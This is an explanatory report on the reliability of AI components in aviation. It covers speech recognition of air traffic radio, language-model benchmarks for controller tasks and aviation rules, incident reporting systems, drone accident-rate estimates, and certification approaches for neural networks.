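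A low average word error rate can still leave many instructions with errors. In the Speedbird example, seven words carry the meaning: the three of the callsign (the aircraft's radio name), "descend", and the three digits of the level. If each word has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all seven are right only 48% of the time. At a 2% error rate, they are all right 87% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in noisy transmissions, so more of the other instructions are intact, but altitudes still need a lower error rate than subtitles do.

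Some researchers score the callsign and the command separately. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) sorts pilots' replies by type of error and level of risk. In one example, a pilot says "ehm" before correctly repeating a descent instruction, and the paper classes the hesitation as harmless.

### Accents, airports and local recordings

Air traffic radio differs from the speech used to train general recognisers. It is noisier, and Wüstenbecker and colleagues cite a rate of six words a second, compared with four in ordinary conversation. Engineers adapt a recogniser by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of recordings.

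Wee and colleagues at Singapore's air force tested how well the result carries over to other accents. They compared untuned Whisper, versions that other engineers had tuned on ATCO2, and their own version, tuned on 37 hours of Southeast Asian controllers' speech. The table gives word error rates. ATCOSIM is a set of clean recordings of German, Swiss and French speakers in simulated control sessions.

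| Recogniser | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Southeast Asian speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small, untuned | 96% | 91% | 123% |
| Whisper Small, tuned on ATCO2 | 43% | 54% | 70% |
| Whisper Small, tuned on local speech | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Whisper Large v3, untuned | 79% | 80% | 93% |
| Whisper Large v3, tuned on ATCO2 | 38% | 46% | 55% |

A word error rate can exceed 100% only if the recogniser inserts extra words. Untuned Whisper Small had a rate of 123%, so it added at least 23 words for every 100 spoken.

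Training on local recordings reduced the error on Southeast Asian speech from 70% to 10%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model trained on ATCO2 had only about two hours of data. But the amount of data can't fully explain the difference, because on ATCO2 itself the model trained on two hours beat the one trained on 37 hours. Matching the training recordings to the place of use seems to matter more than having more of them. The distribution shift works in both directions, so the Singapore model would be a poor choice for the airports in ATCO2.

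The same thing happens between Europe and the United States. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for American English Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, a 2026 preprint, reports that a recogniser tuned on ATCO2 and ATCOSIM had an error rate of 3.9% on ATCOSIM but 30.3% on American radio. Further training on just 55 clips from Houston, New York and San Francisco reduced the American figure to 13.7%. This result doesn't show how the recogniser would perform at a fourth American airport with different place names.

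The 3.9% comes from a test in which no voice appeared in both the training and the test recordings. *ASTRA* quotes 1.2% on ATCOSIM for a model from the same family. If that test used voices from the training recordings, it would have missed about two thirds of the errors on new speakers.

Suitable recordings are scarce. Laws restrict the use of operational radio, and transcribers need to know the phraseology. Researchers have tried two substitutes:

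- **Synthetic speech.** *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026) tuned Whisper Small for ATCO2. With 72 minutes of real recordings, the error rate was 22.7%. With computer-generated speech alone it was 28.1% at best, and 53.9% when the researchers used plain text-to-speech without imitating accents or radio noise.
- **Hobbyists' recordings.** Wüstenbecker and colleagues collected over 2,000 hours of YouTube video in which enthusiasts play air traffic controller online. Three recognisers transcribed the speech and a language model merged their versions. A small recogniser trained only on the result made 21.1% errors on ATCO2, against 35.6% for earlier published systems.

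The YouTube study also shows that pilots are harder to transcribe than controllers. When people checked two hours of the merged transcripts, they found an error rate of 10.2% for controllers' speech and 18.3% for pilots'. A system that checks pilots' replies depends on the less accurate transcripts.

*V2TATC* (2026) found that Whisper, a general speech recogniser, was more robust on the study's recordings than Wav2Vec 2.0, a different recogniser that had been tuned on air traffic speech. The paper suggests that tuning on a small collection erased some of Wav2Vec 2.0's broader knowledge of accents and noise. But the two recognisers also differ in design and original training data, so the comparison can't show how much harm the tuning did.

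The recordings researchers choose may leave out the worst conditions. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) points out that EASA wants such systems tested on unusual cases, yet the common datasets contain few very noisy or cut-off transmissions. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built a newer 203-hour collection but removed noisy segments from the training and validation data. Their test set includes only transmissions with a recognised callsign, which may exclude those where the callsign was cut off.

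### When the system must act on the transcript

An inaccurate transcript can still be useful for tasks that tolerate errors. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested AI models on 250 real radio calls from an airport without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions and plans to each other. OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe (2025) got about 34% of the words wrong, even when given background information about the setting. From its transcripts, Google's Gemma 3 27B (2025) identified the right aircraft in 94.8% of calls and the pilot's intention in 82.8%. Pilots repeat themselves, and a phrase like "turning final" can still be understood with a word missing. But the system got the intention wrong in about one call in six, so it is better suited to predicting where aircraft will go than to keeping them safely apart.

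*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 1,000 ground control transmissions recorded at Singapore's Changi Airport in March 2025. Each model received a correct written transcript of each transmission and had to identify the type of action and its details, such as callsign, taxiway and runway.

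The researchers used a survey of five tower controllers in Beijing to weight each detail by how much harm an error in it could do. A callsign has a weight of 1.00, a runway 0.95, a frequency 0.30 and the name of the next controller 0.25. If an instruction tells an aircraft to contact another controller, a model that gets only the frequency wrong scores (1.00 + 0.25) / 1.55 = 0.81, while one that gets only the callsign wrong scores 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.35. For a taxi or hold instruction, a model that gets the type of action wrong scores zero. A stricter measure counts only transmissions in which the action and every critical detail are right.

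| Model | Released | Risk-weighted score | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 0.68 | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 2025 | 0.69 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 2025 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 0.52 | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.45 | 16% |

GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models have almost the same average, but GPT-5.1 got far more transmissions entirely right. The best models recognised callsigns well, while several Qwen models extracted fewer than one runway in five correctly. Runways make up only 1.4% of the labelled details, so these errors would barely lower an average that counts every detail equally.

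The study gives no score for a person doing the same exercise. The models also had no training examples, so some of their errors may come from unfamiliar labelling conventions. Even so, a system that gets more than half of transmissions partly wrong can't be left to update a ground controller's display by itself.

The results were much worse when the test started from audio. Chang and colleagues ran recordings through five general-purpose speech recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper, and passed the transcripts to GPT-4o-mini. The share of fully correct transmissions fell from 16% to 0%, and the risk-weighted score fell from 0.45 to 0.07 or less.

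A score of almost zero is suspicious, because some transmissions contain only one critical detail, the callsign. If the transcripts said "321" where the answer key said "three two one", the scoring could have marked correct callsigns as wrong. The recognisers were also not tuned for air traffic. The experiment shows that general tools do not work together without adaptation, but it probably exaggerates their transcription errors. It also doesn't show how well GPT-5.1, which did much better on written transcripts, would perform on recorded speech.

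Speed is another limit. GPT-5.1 took 4 seconds per transmission and the Gemini models about 15. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second covers 150 metres in 15 seconds, which can be enough to enter a runway.

### Errors in the checker

Pilots read instructions back so that controllers can catch misunderstandings. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to monitor these readbacks. If a controller assigned a heading of "three three zero" and the pilot read back "three zero", the aircraft would fly 60 degrees off the assigned heading.

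A recogniser that drops one of two identical digits produces the same text as a pilot who says the wrong heading, so automatic monitoring can raise false alarms. Suppose that in every 100 readbacks, pilots make an error in 1 and the recogniser gets an important word wrong in 10. If the monitor flags every mismatch, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false.

Radar can help correct callsigns because it shows which aircraft are nearby. If the transcript contains "Speedbird five two" and the only similar flight in the area is Speedbird 42, software can correct it. *Utilizing Multimodal Data* also uses aircraft positions and the command to recover a callsign even when the transcript is completely wrong. But if both Speedbird 42 and Speedbird 52 are on the frequency, the correction can turn a garbled callsign into a valid one for the wrong aircraft. That error can be harder to notice, because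 a controller might spot a garbled callsign but has no reason to doubt a valid one.

In *AviationLMM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) blame brittle performance on systems that each handle only one kind of data. They propose a single model for radio, radar, video, sensor readings and text, but report no tests.

### Language models as controllers

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine language models play the controller for a real sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's actual transmissions one at a time and wrote the controller's replies. The researchers varied the instructions, examples and conversation history given to the models, and collected 19,440 replies. Another model, GPT-5.5 (2026), rated 4,500 of them from 1 to 5.

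GPT-5.5 gave the replies about 4.1 for callsign handling and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. GPT-5.4, from 2026, had the best overall rating and scored 2.86 for correctness. These scores overstate the models' performance, because the researchers had GPT-5.5 rate only the replies most similar to the real controller's. However, GPT-5.5 rated more harshly than a human expert, who gave 180 of the same replies an average of 3.8 for correctness, compared with GPT-5.5's 2.9. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, which may have made the two sets of scores more similar.

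The models in the test had only the pilot's words, with no radar picture, weather or list of other traffic. A human controller could not have known the right instruction from those words either, so the low score for correctness is partly a result of missing information. A good controller in that position would ask for the information or leave the detail out.

The models often made up information, including winds and altimeter settings, the pressure values that pilots enter so that their altimeters read correctly. House Democrats had feared this kind of fabrication from SMART. An invented altimeter setting could hurt someone. One inch of mercury corresponds to about 1,000 feet, so if the true setting is 29.62 and the model supplies 30.12, the aircraft flies about 500 feet lower than its altimeter shows. Both are ordinary values, so nothing in the message looks wrong.

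To keep mistakes from building up, the researchers replaced each model's earlier replies with the real controller's in some runs, but this made the fabrications worse. The score for avoiding fabrication fell from 2.9 to 2.4. The real controller had volunteered winds and pressure settings, and the models did the same without having the data.

### When the wording changes

A reliable system should give the same answer to two versions of the same question. Ghazanfari and colleagues changed the model's standing instructions from a one-line role description to a long list of rules and prohibitions, but they did not reword the pilot's messages.

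Replies were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they followed the real controller's. With an example conversation included, the three lightest sets of instructions scored 0.243 to 0.244, so moderate changes made almost no difference on average. The heaviest set, which contained many prohibitions, scored 0.159. Under that set, the models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each "Roger" in the conversation record made another more likely. In one run, a model gave that answer three times in a row and failed to send the pilot to the next control tower. The same model named the right tower and frequency when it was given the real controller's earlier messages.

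Some of the rules came from a pilot who had reviewed the models' mistakes in earlier runs. Adding a prohibition for every observed error produced a new kind of failure here, one that an engineer would not predict from any single rule. Tests of single replies might miss it, because the damage accumulates over the conversation.

Language models can also fail when a question resembles a famous one. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) gave several models a simplified version of the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry animals across a river. Some gave long, wrong solutions that fitted the familiar version. Models that review their intermediate steps before answering mostly avoided the mistake. In aviation, a model might make the same mistake with a procedure that differs from the usual one in a single condition. The puzzle was only an illustration, with too few trials to give an error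 rate.

### Knowledge of rules and procedures

*Pre-Flight* is a set of 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations and on international and American aviation rules. Brooker and Hughes tested 44 models up to June 2026. They intend the benchmark for business uses such as training material, not for safety-critical functions.

| Model | Released | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 82.7% |
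| GPT-5 | 2025 | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 79.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 72.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 or earlier | 64.0% |

Newer models have improved, but slowly and not in every case. With 300 questions, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score is about 4 percentage points either way, so its lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

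Aviation professionals at a conference scored around 95%, but the comparison is limited because they were a small group of volunteers who answered only some of the questions. Part of the gap between the professionals and the models also comes from the test. The models failed 53% of the questions on American regulations, against about 23% of those on international rules and ground operations. Brooker and Hughes examined the questions that every model failed and found two where the official answer was wrong and the models were right. Four other American questions refer to diagrams that the models did not receive.

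The models seem to have really failed one question on ground operations, which asks where staff must place a safety cone when an aircraft arrives. Almost every model chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice at airports, but the manual behind the question requires a cone under the tail. The models had learned what people usually do and gave it as the rule. This is a common-cause failure because the models share much of their training material, so a worker who asked a second chatbot to confirm the answer would probably have got the same mistake.

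Brooker and Hughes asked each question once and in one wording, so the scores don't show how often an answer would change on a second attempt. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model couldn't invent a regulation, as a chatbot that answers freely can.

Mechanics work from manuals that differ between aircraft types and sometimes between individual aircraft. *CAMB* (2025) is a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance. Its tasks include describing a fault, tracing its cause, using the manual and recommending a repair. It also tests the search programs that find passages for a language model to read before it answers. These passages are a better source than the model's memory, but the search can introduce errors of its own. For example, it could return a passage from the manual for a slightly different version of the aircraft, and the model could quote it accurately but give the wrong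 torque value for a bolt.

In a 2023 study, Tikayat Ray and colleagues had ChatGPT read reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and name the human factors involved, such as fatigue or distraction. About 61% of the factors it named matched those that safety analysts had assigned. Analysts disagree with each other about such labels, so not every mismatch was an error. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, so its result is weak evidence of how well 2026 models would do.

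Ghazanfari and colleagues cite work at NASA that used language software to classify and interpret notices to pilots, which warn of closed runways and broken lights. Omissions matter as much as fabrications in this task. A fluent summary of 30 notices can leave out one closed runway without containing a false statement, and a pilot can find the omission only by reading the originals.

### Keeping simulated aircraft apart

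Language models have also planned traffic in simulators. *AirTrafficGen* (2025) asked ten models to create scenarios in which no two aircraft came into conflict, and compared the results with random placement of aircraft. Random placement produced an average of 1.2 to 1.8 conflicting pairs per scenario, depending on the scenario's length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, averaged zero at four of the five lengths and 0.1 at the longest. GPT-4.1, also from 2025, averaged between 0 and 0.4. The small Qwen3 8B did no better than random placement at the longest length.

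The better models do more than imitate the form of a traffic plan. But the scenarios with few conflicts are also the easier ones. In two published attempts with 30 aircraft, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded once and failed once. The models could also arrange the aircraft in advance, whereas a controller has to deal with aircraft that are already in the wrong place.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) used a harder, closed-loop test. At each step, a simulator described the positions of small drones in text, and a language model chose each drone's next action. Without special training, the model caused many near mid-air collisions. Training on decisions people had labelled as good gave the best results in all three traffic scenarios, and reinforcement learning came second.

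The untrained model was the most dangerous version, but it had the shortest average flight times because the simulation ended a flight when it had a near-collision. A developer who compared only flight times would have chosen it as the most efficient.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

Benchmarks count wrong answers but can't show whether anyone has acted on one. Neither *Pre-Flight* nor the Bay Area experiment involved a crew. To establish that a chatbot misled a pilot, mechanic or dispatcher, an investigator would need the question, the answer and evidence that the person relied on the answer. A flight recorder would not preserve a question typed on a private phone before departure. Automation bias makes such reliance plausible, particularly when the answer uses correct terminology.

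One legal case documents an airline chatbot that misled a passenger. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for travel after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, and he bought the ticket on that basis. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may have been a language model or a set of prewritten answers, so nobody outside the company can say whether a learned component caused the error.

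## What incident counts and certification studies can establish

Researchers can't calculate how often learned components fail in aviation service because they have neither a count of the failures nor a count of the flights that used these components. Accident investigators sort events by injury and damage, not by type of software, and databases of AI incidents take most of their facts from the press. Engineers seeking approval for a component have a related problem, because they must show that failures are very rare before many aircraft carry it.

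### How a drone crash becomes an accident

The NTSB counts only some drone crashes as accidents. From 2010, a crash without deaths or serious injuries counted only if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds and suffered substantial damage. NTSB (2021) explained that without a minimum weight, it would have had to investigate many small-drone crashes that raised no significant safety issue. Under that rule, a crash that destroyed an 83-pound MK30 drone on a roof would not have counted as an accident if no one was killed or seriously injured.

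NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) dropped the weight limit from the definition. Under the online US federal regulations (eCFR), a crash without serious injuries now counts as an accident if the drone "holds an airworthiness certificate and sustains substantial damage". If a company flies its drones under an exemption instead of a certificate, the loss of a drone still falls outside the definition, though the NTSB can choose to investigate it.

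Damage to propeller blades does not count as substantial. The only reported damage to the drone that struck a cable in Waco was to its propellers, which may be why the NTSB left the case to the FAA. According to FLYING, the NTSB classed the strike as a "non-action event". A year later, another MK30 hit a cable in Huntington Woods and crashed onto a garage. Both drones may have made the same detection error, but a record of accidents would include only the Huntington Woods crash.

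Even a full investigation can produce a misleading entry. The NTSB's report on the February 2025 crash at Pendleton lists a finding under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the MK30 drone carries no pilot. A remote pilot was on duty, but the report describes no mistake by that person. A researcher who sorted crashes by these findings would count this one as pilot error, and one looking for AI failures would miss it because no entry in the report shows whether the obstacle detector was a learned component. The NTSB did not travel to the scene and relied on Amazon's statement that there was no mechanical malfunction.

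The OECD's monitor of AI incidents can count a failure as an AI incident without evidence that AI caused it. Its entry *Amazon Drone Incident* attributes the December 2024 crashes to "an AI malfunction", but nothing in the NTSB's finding points to a learned component. The entry classifies the crashes as an AI incident because the drones are autonomous AI systems and they malfunctioned. By that reasoning, a flat battery would also be an AI failure. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated and its sources are news articles. The OECD warns that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views.

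### Two more ways to collect incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Most reports link to news articles. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. An event qualifies if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. This low threshold is suitable for collecting warnings, but it means the total can't be used as a count of proven AI failures.

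NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports since 1976 from pilots, controllers, mechanics and, more recently, drone operators, and it removes their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, so people have a reason to admit mistakes that caused no damage. NASA warns that the number of reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

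| Record | Where reports come from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB accident reports | Operators and investigators | Near misses, light damage, whether software was learned |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Events without press coverage |
| AI Incident Database | The public, mostly citing news articles | Events without press coverage |
| NASA reporting system | People who work in aviation | Errors that nobody noticed |

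NASA's voluntary reporting system is the best place to look for a near miss that involved bad advice. If a traffic manager caught a dangerous recommendation from SMART, there would be no accident and probably no news story, but the manager could still report it. However, people can report only what they notice, so voluntary reporting is most likely to miss opaque errors. People may also not know whether the tool that misled them contained a learned component.

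Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a gap by comparing two incomplete lists. If one list has a events, the other has b, and c events appear on both, the estimated total is

N = a · b / c

For example, lists of 40 and 30 events with 20 in common give an estimated total of 60. Together they contain 50 different events, so about 10 are missing from both. The method works only if an event's appearance on one list does not make it more likely to appear on the other. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database both depend on news coverage, so they would overlap heavily and the estimate would be too low. NASA's reports would make a better second list, but they omit names, so it is often hard to tell whether two records describe the same event.

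### An accident rate for Amazon's drones

Amazon's drones are one of the few cases in which outsiders can try to estimate an accident rate. Six MK30s have had known accidents in commercial service, three of them in 2025. No public total of deliveries exists for 2025, and FLYING noted in November of that year that Amazon had published no update since passing 100 deliveries in 2023. Amazon gave a rough figure for 2026 that November, when, according to Mint, it said its drones had delivered "hundreds of thousands of packages this year" and were flying nearly 6,000 a day.

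An estimate for 2026 needs five assumptions:

1. The crashes in Richardson, Darlington and Huntington Woods were the only accidents. If there were others, the true rate is higher.
2. Each delivery is one flight, out and back. WOWO's *NTSB gathering information after Amazon delivery drone crashes onto Michigan garage* gives the daily figure as packages, not flights, so the two numbers agree only if each flight carries one package.
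3. Amazon's figures are correct and include its British trial.
4. The Darlington accident counts, even if an object on a moving van hit the drone.
5. Accidents happen independently and at a constant rate.

The result depends mostly on what "hundreds of thousands" means.

| Assumed deliveries, 1 January to 23 November 2026 | Accidents per million deliveries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 15 | 3 to 44 |
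| 500,000 | 6 | 1.2 to 18 |
| 980,000 (steady growth from zero to 6,000 a day) | 3 | 0.6 to 9 |
| 1.96 million (6,000 a day from the start) | 1.5 | 0.3 to 4.5 |

The last row applies the latest daily figure to the whole year, which contradicts Amazon's own total and makes the drones look at least twice as safe as the other rows do. A plausible estimate is between 3 and 15 accidents per million deliveries. With only three accidents, the observed rate could by chance alone be several times higher or lower than the true rate.

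The fifth assumption is also doubtful. In Tolleson, one outdated scan led to two crashes. If common causes often bring down several drones, the intervals in the table are too narrow.

Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At 3 to 15 accidents per million, that would mean 1,500 to 7,500 accidents a year. To keep the yearly number at three, the company would have to reduce its accident rate at least 500-fold. The rate may well fall, but nobody can measure by how much without regular figures for both flights and accidents.

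None of this gives a rate of AI failures. Investigators have not established that a learned component caused any of the three accidents, so the number of AI failures among them could be anywhere from zero to three.

### The rule of three

A system that has never failed can still have a substantial failure rate. Suppose it fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

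(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which also gave the 1.7% limit for SMART's 180 reroutes. It is close to the exact formula even for short runs. For 21 trials without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 14.3%, and the exact formula gives 13.3%.

No injuries have been reported in the MK30's commercial accidents. If it made 500,000 deliveries in 2026, the upper bound on its injury rate is 3/500,000, or 6 per million deliveries. That is encouraging for a small service, but at 500 million deliveries a year, the same bound would allow up to 3,000 injuries annually.

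For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ. The table applies this formula to the failure-rate limits authorities customarily use for large aircraft.

| Worst effect of the failure | Customary limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time at 6,000 hours a day |
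|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50 days |
| Hazardous (level B) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 14 years |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,370 years |

The last column counts each of Amazon's daily flights as a full hour. The MK30's delivery radius is about 7.5 miles, so even the longest trip takes about 15 minutes. At that length, proving that catastrophic failures are rare enough would take about 5,500 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion.

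The hours would also have to come from the same version of the software, in conditions that match its future use. Engineers changed the X-62A's agents almost daily, and strictly speaking each change restarted the count. Simulators can produce hours much faster, but those hours only show how the software performs in the simulated conditions. If a simulator has no yellow runway lines, no number of hours in it will reveal a failure that those lines cause.

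Ordinary software has the same problem. In 1993 the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not establish such low failure rates for life-critical software. Authorities still approve such software because they also examine how engineers specified, wrote and checked it.

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed if the channels fail independently. Engineers can argue for independence from the design, but measuring it doesn't save any time. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and 300,000 hours of testing could support the figure for each channel. But if 1% of one channel's failures also affect the other, the pair fails once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. To meet the limit of one failure in a billion hours, at most one failure in 10,000 may be shared. By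 the rule of three, engineers would need to observe 30,000 failures of one channel and find none that affected the other. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that again takes 3 billion hours.

Tests are much better at finding common failures than at proving that rare ones are absent. With the original version of TaxiNet, the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of simulated runs. A tester who knew nothing about the network would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure within about 33 random runs.

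### Why traced requirements do not fit a neural network

Since testing cannot prove extreme reliability, certification relies heavily on the development process. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) summarises a project by Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations. It explains that existing standards require "explicitly specified behavior" and a trace from that behaviour to the design, such as the source code. An engineer might start with the requirement "warn the crew below 500 feet if the landing gear is up", break it into smaller requirements, and point to the line of code that compares the height with 500. A reviewer can then check that every requirement is implemented and that no code lacks a requirement.

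Engineers can still write the top requirement for a network that locates the corners of a runway, such as a maximum error of 3 pixels. But they can't divide it into requirements for individual weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, because no single weight recognises a white line. The training data partly replace the missing requirements by specifying the correct output for each example. A missing example is therefore like a missing requirement, except that it doesn't show up as a blank entry in a document.

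Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, is a poor measure for neural networks. For the most critical software, engineers must show that their tests have exercised every decision in the code. But a program that runs a neural network repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a handful of images can exercise all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles fog.

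Standards committees recognised early that engineers cannot rely on existing standards for AI, and SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews those standards to explain why. Redman and colleagues saw runtime monitors as one solution, provided that a monitor could detect and stop bad outputs quickly enough. The landing monitors that Dario and colleagues later tested did not come close to meeting that condition.

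### A process for landing networks

EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company, on an alternative to traced requirements. Their first joint report, from 2020, used a camera-based landing system as its example, and a second dealt with detecting other aircraft. Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes a W:

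1. Engineers write requirements for the data as well as for the system, including the airports, weather and light that the images must cover.
2. They collect and label the data, and check them against those requirements.
3. They train the network and verify it on separate data.
4. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.
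5. They test the complete system against its original requirements.

This process can reveal a data set with no wet runways, provided that someone thought to require wet runways. It leaves open how far good test results apply to new images. Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee of a kind. If a network has been tested on n independent images, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

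measured error rate + √(3 / 2n)

For a test of 10,000 images with no errors, this general formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. A camera that takes ten images a second records 1,200 of them in a two-minute approach, so this bound allows about 15 errors per landing. The rule of three, which applies only to tests without errors, gives a much lower bound of 0.03%, but that still allows an error on about one approach in three. Both bounds hold only if the test images are independent and come from the same conditions as later use. Consecutive images of the same runway are not independent, and an airport missing from the test is a different condition.

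Daedalean has also sought level C approval for its visual traffic detector. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (June 2025) reported that the detector had passed two of four audits with the FAA and EASA, and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager then spoke of an approval in early 2026, but EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work does not mention one.

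### Certifying a network that recognises lamps

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) tested the new methods on a far simpler task than landing. Its system, ADIMA, identifies which LED is connected to an aircraft's computer by measuring how the LED's voltage changes with the current. It could serve cabin lighting, at level D, or emergency lighting, at level A. One small network, an autoencoder, compresses each measured curve and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests the device is unfamiliar. A second network, the classifier, decides the LED's colour.

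The researchers measured 80 LEDs, 20 of each of four colours, 20 times each, which gave 1,600 curves. The classifier, a network with a single hidden layer, recognised every colour correctly in the training and validation data. When the researchers connected motors or left the port empty, it named an LED colour every time, usually with a confidence of about 100%. These are silent errors of the most obvious kind, and the autoencoder caught them. The classifier identified only 83.3% of artificially aged LEDs correctly.

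In a later test, the team used a different type of green LED whose curve resembled that of a blue LED. The autoencoder did not flag the curve as unfamiliar, and the classifier labelled the lamp blue. More training would not help, because the measurement did not contain the information needed to tell the two types apart. A sensor that measured colour would provide that information.

Luettig and colleagues then compared their work with EASA's guidance and found 13 objectives they had not covered. Seven of these do not apply at level D, which makes the cabin lighting version much easier to approve than the emergency version. Others concerned plans and procedures outside the project's scope, or required independent checks that a small university team could not provide. The researchers set aside the objectives on explainability and human factors because no crew member interacts with ADIMA. EASA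 wrote much of its guidance for systems that advise pilots, so the guidance fitted an automatic system poorly.

Their second method, which NASA and the FAA support, replaces a fixed list of objectives with an argument for three *Overarching Properties*:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that engineers specified is correct and complete with respect to what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what they specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
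- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Engineers divide each property into smaller claims until they can support every claim with evidence. Luettig and colleagues found several *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt a claim, that they could not remove. They had listed every influence on an LED's curve they could think of, including cable length and temperature, but could not show that the list was complete. They also had no accepted measure of how much test data is enough, and could not be sure they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

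A method that exposes such gaps is useful because a reviewer can see exactly which claims lack support. But the result is discouraging for landing systems, whose runway images contain millions of numbers. The researchers could not prove that their operational design domain was complete, even though they found that a single number was enough to describe each LED's curve.

### Where the rules stand

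EASA's new rules will come in two parts. The first proposal, from November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act. The second will apply those specifications to particular fields of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026, but AVweb found in September 2026 that it had not yet appeared. The June draft of EASA's guidance was open for comments until 12 August. In 2024, Bello and colleagues had expected the guidance's part on advanced automation in 2025 and the rulemaking to finish at the end of 2027.

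The FAA has published less than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, Version I, appeared in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap. The Air Current describes it as a 31-page "living document" with seven guiding principles and a plan to develop methods of assurance. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the FAA acknowledges in the document that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap describes how the agency intends to proceed but contains no test that a product can pass.

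The missing method may come from a joint standard by the American organisation SAE, which calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time, the two organisations aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, the working group's page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

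According to Luettig and colleagues, the forthcoming standard focuses at first on supervised learning in less critical uses. The committee plans a separate study of reinforcement learning for June 2027. A runway detector trained on labelled images could therefore have a standard well before an AI pilot trained by reinforcement learning, such as Swift.

### Approve gradually or wait for better evidence

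Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic favour gradual approval. EASA argues that the amount of evidence required for a system should match its risk and how much people rely on it. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool itself may need no approval. Bailey reports that EASA's first proposal also encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Engineers would then apply what they learn to more critical uses.

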